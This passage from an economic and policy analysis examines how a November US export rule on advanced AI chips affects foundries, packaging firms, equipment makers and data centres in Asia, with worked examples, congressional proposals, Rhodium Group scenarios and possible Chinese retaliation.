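S&P's supply-chain warning mainly concerns makers of chipmaking equipment and exporters of technology hardware in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Taiwanese server makers are already partly affected, because they need licences for most AI servers bound for the five countries. Equipment makers face no new restrictions yet, but the United States could impose them because its export law also covers some foreign machines made with American technology or software. Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chipmaking equipment, earned around two-fifths of its revenue in China in the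 year to March 2025, so tighter limits could cost it a lot. For now, the November rule may even help equipment makers, since Chinese foundries need more machines to make replacements for rented Nvidia chips.

In Malaysia and Singapore, S&P expected cloud companies and data-centre operators to face stricter user checks, remote-access rules and chip monitoring. Much of the cost of complying is fixed, so more rules of this kind would favour large operators even if every company passed the checks. A $1 million-a-year compliance team, for example, would cost 0.1% of revenue for a company with $1 billion in sales but 5% for one with $20 million. S&P also thought Chinese demand for foreign computing power could continue, because China's own chip production is limited.

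The effect on investment could begin before Washington adopts anything. Suppose a company can build a $100 million plant that will be worth $130 million if the rules stay as they are and $60 million if they tighten. S&P gave no probability in the published account, so take 30% for illustration:

- build now: 0.7 × 130 + 0.3 × 60 − 100 = $9 million expected gain
- wait six months and build only if the rules have not tightened: 0.7 × (130 − 100) = $21 million

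The plant is worth building today, but waiting is better unless a six-month delay costs more than $12 million. A credible warning can therefore postpone investment even if the new restrictions never arrive. Such delays also make the November rule's effect harder to measure, because a company that postpones a plant in Johor may be reacting to the rule or to fear of further restrictions.

### The presumption that foundries have to overcome

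BIS also changed the rules for foundries and for outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs), which package chips and check that they work. This part of the November rule has received much less attention than the two licence requirements, but it applies directly to factories in South Korea and Taiwan.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that a foundry may not know how powerful the finished product will be. Under earlier guidance, the foundry had to be suspicious of a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but BIS found that products with fewer transistors could exceed the controlled performance level. A customer could also order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful product.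 Some contracts prevented the foundry from looking at the design file, and even the file might not show how powerful the finished product would be.

In January 2025 BIS therefore put the burden of proof on the companies making and packaging the chips. It began to presume that logic chips, which process data rather than store it, were restricted AI chips if a foundry made them using what the industry calls a 16 or 14 nanometre process, or a newer process with a smaller number. A foundry knows which process it used and can check the number of transistors with the packaging company, so both facts are harder to falsify than a customer's description.

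Companies had three ways to overcome the presumption. The table combines the law firm ArentFox Schiff's explanation with the account of the November change in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026), from the South Korean technology newspaper ETNews.

| Who vouches for the chip | What they have to show | Available to designers in the five countries now? |
|---|---|---|
| A designer BIS has approved or authorised | Performance below the controlled level | Yes |
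| A foundry that packages the chip itself | Fewer than 30 billion transistors, with packaging outside China and other restricted countries | No |
| An OSAT on BIS's approved list | Fewer than 30 billion transistors | No |

The standard limit is 30 billion transistors. BIS has also closed the two transistor-count methods to designers in China, Russia and other countries of concern, and to designers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. Morrison Foerster describes the change more cautiously, saying the affected methods depend on where the designer is located or where its parent has its headquarters. Some companies may therefore still have an option that the table lists as closed.

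Garcia Herrero writes that TSMC and Samsung now need a licence for chips designed in China or the four Southeast Asian countries. This claim is too broad, because the presumption does not apply to chips made with older processes, and an approved designer can still vouch for its own chips.

### One chip from Singapore

Suppose a start-up in Singapore designs a chip that recognises faces in security-camera footage. It wants Samsung to make the chip in South Korea with a 7-nanometre process. Samsung can estimate the number of transistors from the density of that process and the size of the chip:

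- 100 million transistors per square millimetre × 120 square millimetres = 12 billion

The chip is made at seven nanometres, which is below the threshold, so the presumption applies even though nobody would use it to train a large language model. Before 19 November, Samsung could package the chip itself in South Korea, certify that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors and send it to Singapore without a licence. It could also have had the chip packaged by Nepes, an approved South Korean OSAT, which would have checked the transistor count in Samsung's place.

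The transistor count no longer helps, because the designer is in Singapore. Unless BIS approves the start-up as a designer, Samsung has to treat the camera chip as an advanced AI chip. Singapore is one of the five countries, so Samsung needs a licence to ship it there. The start-up would face the same problem if it took the design to TSMC in Taiwan.

The start-up could apply for approval, but it probably cannot use the quicker "authorised" status while it waits. The 2025 rule reserved that status for designers headquartered in Taiwan or in certain groups of US partner countries, which did not include Singapore. From 13 April 2026, the status also required an application for full approval and lasted only 180 days from that application. The start-up's other choice is an older process, such as 28 nanometres, which would avoid the presumption but make the chip larger and less efficient.

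ETNews explains that BIS wants to stop Chinese investors from setting up disguised companies in Southeast Asia and dividing an AI chip into parts that each stay below the limit. Three chips with 12 billion transistors each would pass separately, but together they have 36 billion. The old rule already required companies to count every chip in the finished package, so this worked only if someone combined the parts later or lied about the package. The new rule removes the opportunity for designers in the five countries, but a disguised company could move elsewhere, such as the Philippines, to try again. BIS would then have to rely on foundries to discover the company's real owner, or the Commerce Secretary would have to add another country to the list.

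The burden falls mostly on small and medium-sized designers, which were the main users of the transistor-count methods. It may also discourage countries that want to move from packaging chips to designing them. Malaysia agreed in 2025 to pay the British chip designer Arm $250 million over ten years for designs and training, and local companies that use them for advanced chips will now need US government approval.

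Six of the 24 approved OSATs are South Korean: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semiconductor and Steco. They can still package chips for customers in the five countries, but they can no longer offer to clear those chips without a licence. ETNews reported concern about losing business but did not report any lost orders. The effect on TSMC should be small, because roughly three-quarters of its revenue comes from North American customers. A small OSAT that depends on one designer in Singapore could lose proportionally far more. Mistakes could also be expensive, since BIS said it might blacklist foreign companies involved in evasion or temporarily ban exports to them.

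### Chip measures in the annual defence bill

Some of the further restrictions S&P expects could come from Congress. On 11 November, IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported that senior lawmakers in both parties wanted tighter controls and thought the allegations about Jensen Huang had increased the danger to national security. A week later, Wen's *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (2026) described a push to add several export-control measures to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed this bill every year for more than six decades, so lawmakers often attach proposals that might never get a vote of their own.

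Congress was still weighing the proposed measures as of 3 December, according to the Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). As the headline indicates, their progress depended partly on the president, who can veto the bill.

Earlier bills give an idea of what lawmakers might choose, although the final text may contain different measures:

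- The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give BIS explicit power over remote use of controlled technology. BIS could then regulate the rental directly instead of waiting for someone to move a chip, and might be able to close the route through data centres in the United States.
- The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. A Malaysian operator would find it harder to claim that a missing server was still in its warehouse.
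- The GAIN AI Act would make chip companies offer scarce chips to American buyers before selling them to countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the previous year's defence bill, but the final law left it out.

The last of these shows that support in one chamber does not guarantee a place in the final law. Any proposal that fails before the current Congress ends on 3 January must be reintroduced in the next one, where Democrats will control both houses. S&P's six-month forecast period spans both Congresses, so the forecast could still prove right if the defence bill passes without any chip measures.

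### Rhodium's scenarios for US policy

The research firm Rhodium Group is less sure that Washington will keep tightening. In the firm's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds compare a deal with China, strict enforcement and a path between the two.

They trace the disagreement to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build the next generation of AI. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls believe this process could soon give the leading country a decisive advantage. If they are right, the United States has limited time to use its lead in computing power, and can safely slow its own development only if China slows too. Huang and his allies expect more gradual progress. They argue that strict controls push China to make its own chips and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American ones.

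Rhodium estimates how many times more computing power would be installed in the United States than Chinese companies could use at home and abroad, under scenarios that include a deal and strict enforcement. In the deal scenario, President Trump would let Chinese companies rent US chips through American hyperscalers. In the strict enforcement scenario, the government and Congress would restrict remote access, stop chip smuggling and reverse the approvals for H200 sales to China.

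| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production expands slowly | 2030, if it expands quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with China | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If the United States has the same computing power in both scenarios, these ratios also show how much Chinese companies would lose from strict enforcement compared with a deal:

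- 2027: 1 − 7/12 = about 42%
- 2030 with slow Chinese production: 1 − 5/17 = about 71%
- 2030 with fast Chinese production: 1 − 3/5 = 40%

By 2030, the pace of Chinese production therefore matters about as much as US policy. Strict enforcement with fast Chinese production leads to the same fivefold gap as a deal with slow production. This helps explain why S&P's warning includes equipment makers in Japan and South Korea, whose machines affect how quickly Chinese production can grow.

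Under a deal, ByteDance could rent chips in Johor again, but from a company such as Microsoft instead of a local neocloud, so the old rental business in Southeast Asia would not return. BIS could move toward this arrangement without changing the November rule by approving licences for American cloud companies and refusing them to others.

Rhodium thinks a muddled middle path may be the most likely outcome, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology figures in the White House will stop the government from committing fully to either policy. This is compatible with S&P's forecast, since the government could add one restriction by May and relax another. It may be the hardest outcome for Asian suppliers to plan for. A South Korean OSAT could adapt to a permanent ban or exemption, but it has little reason to build a new line for customers whose status may change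 with the next summit.

### How China could retaliate

BIS issued the rule days before Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Rhodium describes American concern about retaliation, which is weaker evidence than a Chinese announcement, and its summary of the scenarios does not specify what Beijing might do. S&P Global's August brief noted that China was moving from broad tariffs to targeted measures aimed at sanctions enforcement and technology dependencies. The brief predates the rule by three months, so it describes China's general approach rather than its response to BIS.

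Rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in powerful magnets and many electronic parts, are an obvious candidate for Chinese restrictions because China refines most of the world's supply. Chinese officials named them in an earlier dispute over technology. On 9 October 2025 the commerce ministry announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. It said it would review applications case by case for goods used to make logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or advanced memory. China suspended those rules a month later under a truce with Washington, originally until 10 November 2026. Any expectation of the same response to the November rule is an inference from that episode.

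The 2025 rules show how a dispute between Washington and Beijing could affect a factory in South Korea. Chipmaking machines contain rare-earth magnets in their motors, and some have protective coatings made with yttrium, another rare earth. For a machine worth $5 million, the 0.1% limit is only $5,000 of Chinese material. A Japanese manufacturer could have needed Beijing's permission to deliver such a machine to Samsung, and a long review would have delayed Samsung's production, including for American customers. The 14-nanometre threshold is also almost the same as the one BIS uses for its presumption, so the two governments could require licences at different stages of making the same chip.

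China can also pressure companies that follow US rules. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 allows Chinese companies to sue those that help carry out foreign measures Beijing considers discriminatory. If Samsung turned away a Chinese-owned designer because of the November rule, the designer could try to sue under this law. Samsung has a large memory factory in Xi'an, SK Hynix has one in Wuxi and TSMC makes chips in Nanjing, so all three have property and staff within reach of Chinese courts and regulators. But Beijing has reasons to be selective, because Chinese phone and server makers buy memory from Samsung and SK Hynix and would suffer from any interruption at the two companies' factories.
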